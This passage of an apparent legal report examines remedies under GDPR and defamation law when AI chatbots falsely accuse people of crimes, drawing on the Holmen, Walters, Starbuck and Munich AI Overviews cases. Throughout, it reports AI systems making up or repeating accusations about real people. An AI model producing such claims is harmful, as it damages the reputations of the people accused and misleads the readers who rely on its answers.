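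A name filter is the easiest fix to carry over to a new release, because it works outside the model and the company can apply it to any release. But the company must keep the filter in place indefinitely, since the model's weights may still contain the claim. With unlearning or editing, the company must keep the test questions and the list of pages that make the accusation, and repeat the work for each release that learns the claim. Alternatively, it can remove the accusation from the training data before training the next release.

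## The right to accurate personal data

A company that unlearns or blocks the accusation against Maureen Tilsby may be doing so voluntarily, and could stop at the next release. European data protection law might require it to act. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can challenge false data about themselves without showing that it damaged their reputation. Britain kept nearly the same rules when it left the EU, so Tilsby can rely on them if Harnsey is a British town.

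### Accuracy, rectification and erasure

The GDPR covers personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, even if nobody complains. They must take every reasonable step to erase or correct without delay any data that is inaccurate for the purpose for which they use it.

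Article 16 gives people a right to rectification, under which they can have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed, for example with a supplementary statement. If a company's file correctly recorded that the police had charged Tilsby with theft but left out her acquittal, she could ask the company to add it.

Article 17 gives people a right to erasure on certain grounds, but inaccuracy is not one of them. Tilsby would probably have to argue that the company had no lawful basis for using the data, or object to its use under Article 21, in which case the company would need an overriding reason to continue. The right to erasure also has an exception for freedom of expression and information.

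These rules are much harder to apply to a model's weights than to a credit agency's records, where a clerk can find a false debt and delete it.

### noyb's argument for Holmen

The privacy group noyb has tried to apply the accuracy rule to ChatGPT's false claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen was a convicted murderer. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), addressed to the Norwegian data protection authority, relies on Article 5(1)(d) alone. noyb asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to "fine-tune" its model (train it a little further) so that its answers about Holmen are accurate. It also asks for a temporary limit on the use of his data and suggests a fine.

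The argument's first premise, that the output is personal data, is hard to dispute because the answer gave Holmen's full name, his home town and the right number of sons. Hamburg's data protection authority takes a narrow view of how the GDPR applies to language models, but even it accepts in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that people have rights over a chatbot's output. The best objection is that an output may not identify a particular person. An answer about "Maureen Tilsby" that mentions no town or job, for example, might refer to any of several women, or to none of them. OpenAI can't rely on this objection in Holmen's case, because the details in the answer identify him.

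The next premise is that the output is false. According to the complaint, Holmen has never been accused or convicted of a crime. But false information isn't always inaccurate in the legal sense, because accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. The EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's wrong exam answers were not inaccurate data, since their purpose was to show what the candidate knew. OpenAI could argue that the purpose of a language model is to produce probable text, and that ChatGPT did so. That argument might suit a tool for writing novels, but it is much less convincing when a user types "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" and receives what looks like a factual answer.

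OpenAI's better objection is that Article 5(1)(d) calls for "every reasonable step", and noyb doesn't name one that OpenAI failed to take. noyb infers the breach directly from the false answer. OpenAI has replied that the complaint concerns an older version of ChatGPT that couldn't search the web, and noyb concedes that the newer version may be less likely to repeat the claim. noyb's case would be stronger if it identified a precaution that OpenAI omitted, such as testing before release whether the model makes up crimes about private people. The developers of Apertus ran tests of this kind.

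noyb also argues that a disclaimer doesn't cure the inaccuracy. OpenAI warns users that "output may not always be accurate" and may not reflect real people or facts. noyb treats this as an admission that the model cannot comply with the accuracy rule, which goes too far, because a company can admit to making mistakes and still correct the ones that people report. But noyb is right that a warning isn't a correction. It doesn't tell the reader which sentence is false, and the GDPR requires controllers to correct or erase inaccurate data, not to warn people that some of it may be wrong. OpenAI's best answer is that the warning affects how people use ChatGPT, and therefore the purpose by which to judge its accuracy. That would be easier to accept if ChatGPT didn't search the web for people's names in order to answer such questions better.

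The last premise is that blocking or replacing an answer leaves the inaccurate data inside the model. Holmen and noyb share this worry, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*. If they are right, OpenAI still holds false data about Holmen, much as an employer still holds an inaccurate personnel file after locking it in a drawer.

The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* instead describes the worry as false information in the training data. But noyb's search of newspaper archives suggests that the training data contains no such claim about him. The weights may not contain a specific claim about him either, only a tendency to produce crime stories about unfamiliar names. OpenAI's strongest objection is therefore that there was never any stored data to erase. OpenAI could not make that objection in Tilsby's case if its model had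 learned the accusation from the Harnsey newspaper. Her case would depend on whether weights count as personal data when they make a false sentence about her probable.

### Whether weights contain personal data

The Hamburg data protection authority argues that a language model does not store personal data. Models process text as tokens, which are often fragments of words. In the authority's example, the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), a typical program splits the name into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the last word into "gel" and "ogen". The model learns how these pieces tend to follow one another in different contexts, and it uses the same pieces in unrelated words. According to the authority, the full name does not appear anywhere in the model, and training turns information about individuals into general patterns that no longer refer to anyone.

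In its legal argument, the authority compares weights with things the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these points to a particular person, or to an object that belongs to one. In the authority's view, a fragment such as "ller" doesn't, and nor does a number describing how often it follows "Mü". It concludes that the weights don't "relate to" Mia Müller, whatever information somebody could extract from them.

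The authority also addresses the objection that models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data. It points out that a model can generate a true detail by coincidence. To show that the detail came from training, an attacker needs expertise and usually a copy of the training data, and the attack may be illegal in Germany. The Court of Justice counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't require disproportionate effort.

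The argument about tokens would also imply that the Harnsey article is not personal data, because its letters are meaningless on their own and also appear in articles about football. But the article is obviously personal data. A more useful test is whether somebody can get the information back. The authority is right that no key can restore all the training data from a model, as a key can restore an encrypted file. However, Tilsby's complaint concerns one sentence, which the model may have learned very well.

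The argument about effort also applies poorly to Tilsby's case. Holmen simply asked ChatGPT who he was, without using any kind of attack. Comparing a model's answers about Tilsby with its answers about an invented cook can also rule out coincidence, lawfully and with little effort, without access to the training data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position a few months after the Hamburg paper. Its *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), which the Irish regulator had requested, rejects any general rule that models are anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters (its weights), even though the numbers look nothing like the original text. Regulators should therefore examine each model individually. For a model to count as anonymous, the company must show that the chance of somebody obtaining personal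 data about the people in the training data is insignificant, whether through a deliberate attack or by accident in an ordinary conversation.

The EDPB also observes that people may be able to obtain "accurate or inaccurate (because statistically inferred) personal data" from a model. This helps noyb, because it suggests that a false inference about someone can count as data in the model. But the EDPB's test concerns people whose data the company used in training. It is unclear whether the test would cover Holmen if a model had never learned anything about him, even though the false answer would still be personal data.

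Other German regulators seem closer to the EDPB than to Hamburg. When the federal commissioner (BfDI, 2025) opened a public consultation, it stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the regulator in Baden-Württemberg considers that numbers that encode data may identify a person. The regulator expects providers to check whether outsiders could obtain personal data as output.

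*Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the law firm VISCHER, proposes a compromise in which whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who has access to the output. The same weights might contain personal data when a tenant-screening service uses them to look up applicants by name, but not when a factory uses them to translate manuals. This is sensible for companies that use a model, but it changes little for OpenAI or Google, whose users ask about all kinds of people.

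The EDPB has the better argument for claims a model has learned, and the Hamburg authority's reasoning works best for claims a model makes up. Only the Court of Justice can settle the dispute, and it had not done so when the Hamburg authority published its paper.

### What each view means for a later release

Suppose Tilsby complains, the company blocks the spring release's false answer, and the autumn release repeats the accusation. In Hamburg's view, the accuracy rule doesn't apply to either model. Each false answer is a new use of her personal data, so she can again demand that the company rectify or erase the output. The company could presumably comply by blocking the answer again, and she would have no claim concerning the weights.

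In the EDPB's view, both models may contain personal data about her, and she could ask the company to correct or erase that data in the weights as far as is reasonable. A block might then not be enough. But a regulator that had examined the spring model would have to examine the autumn model separately, and the company might present new evidence that nobody can obtain personal data from that model.

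A company's training text may be a more promising target than the weights. A stored copy of the Harnsey article is a document about a named woman, so it is personal data under either view. The Hamburg authority also insists that developers must respect people's rights during training. Removing the article or adding the correction to it could help with every later release trained on that text. The company might object that its copy accurately records what the newspaper published, or that it can't find every page about her.

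The EDPB lists several measures that would help with the next release. A company could wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights. It could also let people report claims that a model has memorized, then reproduce those claims and try to make the model unlearn them. However, these are examples of safeguards that can help a company show it has a legitimate interest in using the data, a legal basis that doesn't require consent. Tilsby usually can't insist on any particular one.

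### The complaint's route to Dublin

No regulator has yet decided Holmen's complaint. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop system, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin in September 2023 and planned to have its Irish company provide ChatGPT to European users from February 2024, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*.

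noyb tried to keep the complaint in Norway by directing it at OpenAI's American company. It argued that the Irish office had no real control over the model, partly because a LinkedIn search had found only 22 employees, most of them in sales and customer support. This did not work. noyb filed the complaint on 20 March 2025, and by 30 June Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had become the lead authority. noyb's public log has no later entry and still lists the case as pending, 20 months after filing.

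An earlier complaint followed the same course. In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about a person and that OpenAI would not correct it. According to LexisNexis' *noyb lodges EU GDPR complaint with Austrian DSB against OpenAI* (2024), OpenAI had conceded that it couldn't fix such errors and called factual accuracy "an area of active research". The Austrian authority decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and the DPC passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2024), listed the complaint as still pending 19 months after filing.

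The Italian regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for many breaches, including one of Article 5(1)(d), as Chiara (2025) reports. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 on procedural grounds, because the DPC had become OpenAI's lead authority, according to the web page *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*. The court did not find that OpenAI's practices were lawful, so the question of accuracy remains open.

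The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,160 new cases, 45% more than the year before, and many complainants had used AI, which made their documents longer and more complicated. The commission concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025 and notified other European regulators of 163 amicable resolutions, in which the two sides settle and the regulator doesn't rule on the law.

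In one such settlement, a person in the Netherlands had asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used in training. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data was not linked to identities and had no index of people. It said it could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about the person. It said it had searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. When the complainant objected to the use of their data for training, OpenAI said it would filter their verified personal data out of future training runs.

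The case concerned access to data and the right to object, so it doesn't show how the DPC would treat a false claim. The case took 19 months from the complaint to the signed record.

The Data Protection Commission has offered little public guidance on accuracy in the meantime. Its September report on its supervision of AI, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object and data minimisation, but none for accuracy or rectification. The commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, that it had been in contact with several technology companies about AI agents and model training, but those talks don't decide individual complaints.

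### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains that, under one amendment, information would have counted as personal data only for a holder who could identify the person. An AI company could then have argued that the weights contained no personal data about Tilsby as far as it was concerned, because it had no means of finding her in them.

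The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, opposed this change. A compromise draft of May 2026 deleted it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. None of this is law yet. As of late October, the European Parliament had yet to agree its own position, and the institutions must then negotiate a joint text.

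The Council wants to make it easier to train AI on personal data. noyb's *AI* (2026) describes a new Article 88bis under which companies would generally have a legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI". noyb calls this an expropriation and argues that the article's safeguards only repeat existing duties. White describes the same part of the text more neutrally, as clarifying the legal basis and the need for safeguards.

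noyb is campaigning against the proposal, but its reading would matter to Tilsby. Article 88bis as described would leave the accuracy rule alone. It would make it harder for her to demand erasure on the ground that the company had no right to use the Harnsey article in the first place. She could still object under Article 21, since the Council's text refers to that right.

### How British law compares

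The UK GDPR contains the same rules on accuracy, rectification and erasure, under the same article numbers. The Data Protection Act 2018 adds that data is inaccurate if it is "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", which covers a claim about a theft that never happened. People can complain to Britain's own regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), without going through Ireland's. They can also ask a court to order the company to comply. EDPB opinions don't bind the ICO, and changes to the EU's GDPR won't apply in Britain unless Parliament adopts them.

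In a 2024 consultation on accuracy in generative AI, the ICO took the view that how accurate a model's output must be depends on what people will use the model for, so a source of information about real people can't make things up the way a tool for writing fiction can. In its older guidance on AI, the ICO acknowledged that correcting or erasing data inside a model might require retraining or deleting the model. That guidance dealt with simpler models, and no British regulator or court appears to have applied it to a chatbot's false claim about a private person.

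### What Tilsby can obtain today

Tilsby should write first to the company that runs the chatbot, enclosing the false answer, the question that produced it and the newspaper's correction. The company normally has one month to respond. The correction is important evidence. In a 2022 case about Google's search results, the EU's Court of Justice held that someone asking for false information to be removed must supply the evidence that can reasonably be expected of them, but doesn't have to win a lawsuit first. British courts can take that decision into account.

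She can ask for rectification of the answers, erasure of the accusation from the weights, and removal of the article from the company's future training data. Rectification is the most likely to succeed, and the company will probably deliver it with an output block. Erasure depends on the dispute about weights and on the technical limits of unlearning. Removal is legally simpler, but companies say they can't reliably find people in their training data. She could help by sending the web addresses of the Harnsey article and every copy she knows about.

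If a tenant-screening service or an employer uses the model to look her up, she can also write to them. The Hamburg authority expects any organisation that runs a chatbot to handle requests about the chatbot's output, even if another company built the model. If an answer came from retrieval, she can also contact the websites and search engines involved.

If the company refuses, someone in the UK can complain to the ICO, and someone in the EU can complain to their national authority, which will probably send a case about ChatGPT to the Irish regulator. Holmen's experience suggests that the company could replace the model before the complaint is resolved.

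The duty of accuracy applies to every release, so a company can't justify repeating a false accusation in a new model by saying it dealt with a complaint about an earlier one. But the earlier remedy may not carry over to the new model, and the person would then have to notice the new false answer and complain again.

A regulator could avoid this by wording its order broadly. Article 58(2)(d) lets it order a company to bring its use of data into line with the GDPR in a specified way, and doesn't obviously limit the order to one version of a model. noyb asks for changes to OpenAI's "model", in the singular, so it is unclear whether the request covers later models. An order that named the accusation and required the company to test each new release for it before launch would be much more useful to somebody like Tilsby, but no regulator appears to have issued one.

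The nearest precedents are two commitments by OpenAI. Its undertaking to the Dutch complainant covers future training runs. In May 2026, the company also agreed with Canadian regulators to limit the personal information used to train new ChatGPT models, according to MLex's *OpenAI reaches deal with Canadian regulators to limit private data* (2026). Neither commitment addresses whether the information is true. A filter for Tilsby's email address would also miss the Harnsey article, which gives her name and job.

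## Defamation: whose statement it is and whether readers take it as fact

If people think less of Maureen Tilsby because a chatbot falsely called her a thief, she may have a claim for defamation in addition to her rights under data protection law. Defamation law covers false statements that damage a person's reputation. A court can award compensation or order the defendant not to repeat the statement.

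An American claimant generally has to prove four things, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a law firm's briefing:

1. The defendant published the statement, which means communicating it to at least one person other than the claimant.
2. It was a false statement of fact about the claimant.
3. The defendant was at fault, for example through carelessness.
4. The statement harmed the claimant's reputation.

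English law is easier on claimants because the defendant has to prove that a damaging statement is true, and the claimant usually doesn't have to prove that the defendant was careless.

Publication can be hard to establish if only the victim has seen the answer. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it gave that particular false answer only to him. In the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Google argued that the activist Robby Starbuck had not alleged who received its AI tools' false answers about him. The court let his claim go ahead in July, partly because he described two people who had come to him about such answers. Starbuck also relied on output from Google's AI stating that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google objected that he was relying on the tool for this figure while complaining that it made things up.

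Tilsby could probably prove publication and falsity with ordinary evidence, such as a neighbour's screenshot and the newspaper's correction. It is harder to say whether an answer composed by a model is the company's own statement, and whether a reader who knows chatbots make mistakes takes it as fact.

### Section 230 and text that a model composes

In the United States, an online company can often defeat a defamation claim by showing that someone else wrote the words. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that another person provided. If a neighbour posts on Facebook that Tilsby stole from the holiday fund, she can sue the neighbour but not Facebook's owner, Meta.

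Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for content it helped to create. Many courts ask whether the company materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes several cases. In one, a man searched for his own name and found a Google result that wrongly linked him to a court case about a serious offence. Google had removed spaces and changed the font in other people's text. A federal appeals court held that these edits had not contributed to the false accusation, so Section 230 protected Google. Two trial courts also protected autocomplete suggestions, because these indicated only that other people had connected the claimant's name with certain words. But a website that paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records lost its protection because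 it had helped cause the unlawful disclosure.

In the Google case, Google displayed words that already existed, whereas a model generates its own wording and can produce an accusation that nobody had made before. In 2023, Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft because Bing's AI summary had wrongly merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, a man convicted of seditious conspiracy, joining the two with the word "however." Bing could make this error even if no website had confused the men. A court sent the dispute to arbitration in 2024, so it may never lead to a public ruling on authorship.

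AI companies have arguments for protection under Section 230. A chatbot writes only when a user prompts it, and it draws on text that other people published. Some scholars regard it as a neutral tool, like an algorithm that ranks posts, because the same process produces lawful and unlawful answers. But a user who asks "Who is Maureen Tilsby?" contributes nothing to the answer except her name. If no page in the training data accuses her, it is hard to see who other than the company could have provided the accusation. Other scholars, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, place AI products on a spectrum, with Section 230 more likely to cover those that work like a search engine than those that create new text.

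Commentators also disagree about what the law should be. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* warns that immunity would leave nobody accountable for generated falsehoods. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) describes the chatbot as the speaker of its answers, but warns that excluding generative AI from Section 230 could hold back innovation. The risk to innovation is a reason for Congress to change the law, but it does little to show that the existing wording covers text a company's own model composed. Quinn Emanuel still called the question of coverage unsettled in February 2026. Google could have raised Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's claim, but relied on publication, fault and damages instead.

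### The Munich judgment

A German court has answered the question of authorship much more directly, in a case about two publishing companies. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop associating the companies with scams (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). The false claims had appeared in AI Overviews, the model-written summaries that Google shows with its search results.

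One of the companies runs an online shop for 12 publishing brands, and the other is part of the same group. When somebody typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". On 20 January 2026, searching for the suggested phrase produced an overview that began with "Yes" and falsely described the business as known for dubious practices. It then listed features of the supposed scam and recommended what victims should do. A search on 26 January gave a similar result. The overviews wrongly connected the publishers with other firms that really were dubious. The first source they cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers.

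The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, so they submitted the complaint again. A search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. The overviews eventually changed, and a later version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

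Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information, and that German law made it responsible only after someone had notified it of an obvious violation. It said the complaint hadn't shown one, because Google couldn't know whether the publishers had links to the other firms. It also pointed to reviews by customers who said they had paid for subscriptions they didn't receive.

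The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because Google's AI had summarized and evaluated the search results in its own words and under its own headings. Most importantly, the overviews contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google had introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms, so it was responsible for the result whether or not it was at fault.

In 2018, Germany's highest civil court treated search engines more leniently because people can't make sense of the internet without them and a search company can't investigate what every website publishes. The Munich court did not accept either reason for AI Overviews, because ordinary links already let people find their way around the web and Google could compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting the people who wrote them. Google had not made that comparison even after the publishers complained.

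The court left open whether this duty to check begins only when somebody complains, but it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. With that limit, the victim of a falsehood that takes some work to disprove might have no remedy, because the linked websites had never made the false statement and Google would have no duty to act on it.

Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order. The publishers lost on two points. They had not disproved a claim that they worked with a debt collector, and the court considered the claim too mild to require Google to prove it. Another statement the publishers complained about did not appear in either overview.

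Google also argued that an order was unnecessary because machine learning had already changed the text. The court disagreed because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty, and nobody could be sure that its algorithms would not repeat the statements. The order covers the statements in AI Overviews and names no particular model, so it should still apply when Google replaces the model that writes them.

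The judgment applies to private people only by analogy, but the analogy is close because the court based the companies' protection on a right that German law gives primarily to individuals. A private person could also bring data protection claims, which the publishers could not.

### Google's appeal and the case against the judgment

In June, Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The court had granted an interim injunction, which it can do on affidavits and documents without a full trial. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview content* reports the company's view that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way AI Overviews display web pages.

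Google may be able to rely on a Berlin ruling of 1 June, in which a perfume company complained that AI Overviews used its trademarks to promote cheaper imitations. The Berlin court held that users recognize the overviews as summaries of other people's websites. But the law firm SKW Schwarz, comparing the two cases in *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), notes that the Berlin overviews largely stayed within the search results and had a link for every statement. The Munich overviews contained accusations that appeared nowhere else. The Berlin court was also deciding whether Google had used a brand in its own advertising, not whether it had made a statement about somebody.

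Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) criticizes the Munich judgment more broadly. Search engines have long selected and arranged information automatically, so it is unclear why a summary in natural language should automatically count as the company's own statement. Full liability could also lead companies to suppress too much. This is a reasonable objection to treating every faithful summary as Google's own speech, but it is much weaker when the model adds an accusation that no source contains.

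Other German courts have taken a similar direction to Munich's. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* cites a September 2025 Hamburg ruling that applied personality rights to a falsehood a chatbot made up. A related unfair competition case from Hamm can go to the Federal Court of Justice, which may then settle some of these questions nationwide.

### Why Mark Walters lost

Even if an answer is the company's own statement, it isn't defamatory unless a reasonable reader would take it as fact. *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025, is the best-known ruling on this point. Mark Walters hosts nationally broadcast radio programmes and is a public figure, so his case also applies to Tilsby only by analogy.

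The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely told him that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling the group's money. Law professor Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* describes three grounds on which the court ruled for OpenAI.

The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have thought the answer stated "actual facts". ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit, which was more recent than its training data. OpenAI's terms of use also included a warning about inaccurate output. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses", and he had the real court document to compare with the answer. He worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

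The court also found that OpenAI was not at fault, either through negligence or under the stricter test for public figures. It also found that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, which also undermined any claim to presumed damages (compensation without proof of loss). He couldn't get punitive damages because he had not first asked OpenAI for a retraction.

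Very little of this would apply to a landlord who asks a chatbot about Tilsby. The landlord has no court document to check, may never have noticed a chatbot making things up, and probably gets no specific warning that the chatbot lacks information about Tilsby. The landlord would see only the same general notice that AI can make mistakes.

### How much a warning should count

AEI, an American think tank, defends the *Walters* ruling, arguing that it encourages AI companies to be open about their products' problems. That is a good argument for specific warnings, because a user who reads "I cannot open this link" has a reason to doubt the summary that follows. A notice that appears with every answer is much less useful.

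Goldman points out that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, defamation lawsuits over AI output are pointless. Every AI company could protect itself with a one-sentence disclaimer, no matter how many people believed its model's false answers.

Google made a similar argument in Munich, saying that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. LG München I rejected it by comparing AI Overviews to newspaper front pages. German law recognizes that some people read only the headline, so a publisher can't defend a false headline by pointing to the article inside. The court considered an AI Overview just as self-contained and found no sign in it that the content might be unreliable. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if everybody had to check all the links.

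Disclaimers may also lose their effect as models improve. According to Inforrm, a British media law blog, people are likely to rely on AI answers without checking them as they come to trust the systems more, even when there is a disclaimer. Companies encourage this trust when they advertise their products as accurate research assistants.

A Minnesota case may show how American courts treat a false AI answer that readers believed. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, alleges that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers told the company why they had backed out. The case returned to state court in January 2026 because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy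 (2026), a law blog.

A disclaimer also protects only the people who see it. If a tenant-screening service copies a false answer about Tilsby into its own report, the landlord may not know that the answer came from a chatbot.

### England's serious harm test

Under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, a statement isn't defamatory in England and Wales unless it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. According to Inforrm, a claimant would probably struggle to meet this test on facts like those in *Walters*, where the statement's only reader didn't believe it.

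Chatbot answers also make the test harder because two people who ask about Tilsby may get different answers, whereas everyone who opens a newspaper's website sees the same article. If 40 people ask about her while the spring release is available, and 12% of its answers contain the false accusation, about five people will receive it, and she may not know who they are.

However, a false answer can do serious harm even if few people see it. One could be enough if it reached the head teacher deciding whether to renew Tilsby's contract. A warning would matter here too, since a head teacher who took it seriously might check the story and find the correction.

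### A story the model learned and a story it made up

Suppose one company's model learned the false story about the £6,000 from the Harnsey newspaper, while another company's model made up a similar theft. The law may treat the two answers differently, even though neither company intended to harm Tilsby and users might receive almost the same sentence from both.

In English and American law, a person who repeats a libel is generally as responsible for it as the person who first published it. Quinn Emanuel warns that this also applies to people who repeat falsehoods that an AI system generated. If a model's answer counts as the AI company's own statement, the rule should also apply to the company when its model repeats a newspaper's falsehood. The company could not then defend itself by showing that the newspaper had published the story first.

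Naming the newspaper would not help much either. "The Harnsey newspaper reported that Tilsby stole £6,000" is literally true, but it leaves the reader thinking she is a thief. Adding that the newspaper withdrew the story because of a bank error would leave a very different impression.

The Munich court took a similar view of claims that might have come from customers' reviews. By rewording them in an overview, Google had made them its own, and it could not prove them true by pointing to anonymous reviews. But the check the court expected of Google is better at catching invented claims than repeated ones. A made-up theft would match none of the linked pages, whereas a summary of an uncorrected copy of the Harnsey article would match its source, and the company would notice the problem only if it also found the correction. An answer that came from the model's weights would have no linked pages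 to compare it with, so the company would have to search for some.

In the United States, Section 230 might reverse the two companies' positions. A company whose model made up the theft could name no other source, but one whose model repeated the newspaper's story could argue that the newspaper had provided the accusation. This argument would be strongest for an answer that quoted a page the system had just fetched. It would be weaker for an answer generated from the model's weights, and weaker still if the model had made the story worse, for example by saying a court had convicted her.

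The company would presumably also have to show that its model learned the story from the newspaper, but developers can seldom trace an answer to particular documents. If the company searched its training data and found the Harnsey article, it would have a defence for the spring release, but it would also know which page to remove before training the next model.

The story's origin matters less to whether readers take it as fact, because they see only the answer, though a learned story may be more convincing than an invented one. An expert for OpenAI testified in *Walters* that the false answer contained contradictions and other "red flags", according to the ABA Journal. A model that invents the story may well accuse Tilsby of a different offence each time, which would give an attentive user a reason to doubt it. A user who asks three times and gets the same £6,000 and the same holiday fund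 has much less reason to doubt the story.

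## Defamation: fault, notice and the next release

Even if a US court accepts that a chatbot's false answer about Maureen Tilsby is the company's own statement, and that a landlord believed it, she must still prove that the company was at fault. This is harder than proving a newspaper was at fault, because nobody at the company wrote the answer or read it before the landlord did. Her case gets much stronger if she complains and the company does nothing. But if the company has since replaced the model, its lawyers can argue that she complained about a different product.

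### What fault means when a model wrote the words

A public figure suing for defamation has to prove actual malice. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), this has meant that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The name is misleading, because the rule has little to do with ill will. The evidence must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

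When the defendant is an organization, the claimant must prove that the people responsible for the publication had actual malice, as Judge Meghan Adams (2026) explains in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At a newspaper, those people might be the reporter and the editor. At an AI company, hundreds of people may have worked on the model, and perhaps none of them has ever heard of the person its false claim is about. Actual malice is therefore almost impossible to prove unless someone has complained to the company.

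In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed states to set a lower standard for private individuals, as long as they required some fault. Most states chose negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. The Court reasoned that private people have not sought attention and have fewer opportunities to answer a falsehood in public. Tilsby, for example, had only one correction in a local paper. She would probably remain a private figure even if the story about her went viral, because being accused doesn't by itself make someone a public figure.

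At least when the statement concerns a matter of public interest, a private person who proves only negligence can generally recover only for harm she can show, and she must prove actual malice to recover presumed or punitive damages.

It is less clear what counts as negligence when a model composes the answer. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, law professor Eugene Volokh compares this kind of negligence claim to one about a badly designed product. On this view, Tilsby would have to identify a practical precaution the company left out. She might point to tests like those the Apertus developers ran. The company would reply that every model makes some mistakes, and the court in *Walters* found no negligence by OpenAI. Arguing about a model's design also takes expert witnesses. It is much simpler to show that the company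 received a letter about a specific false claim and kept publishing the claim.

### Starbuck's complaints about an older model

Robby Starbuck, an activist suing Google in Delaware, complained both before and after Google changed its model. He alleges that in 2023 the Bard chatbot falsely linked him to a white supremacist. That December he posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and asked for a retraction. A Google employee contacted him the same day. On February 8, 2024, Google combined Bard with its newer Gemini under the Gemini name, and two weeks later Starbuck posted again. The employee then wrote that she had tried and failed to help him, and had resigned.

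Google's legal department received written complaints from Starbuck dated July 31 and August 12, 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 statements that he dates between August 14 and October 17 of that year. Most, by his account, falsely accuse him of crimes or other misconduct, and four falsely connect him with the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Google does not contend that any of the 22 are true. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that Google argued Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named anybody who was misled.

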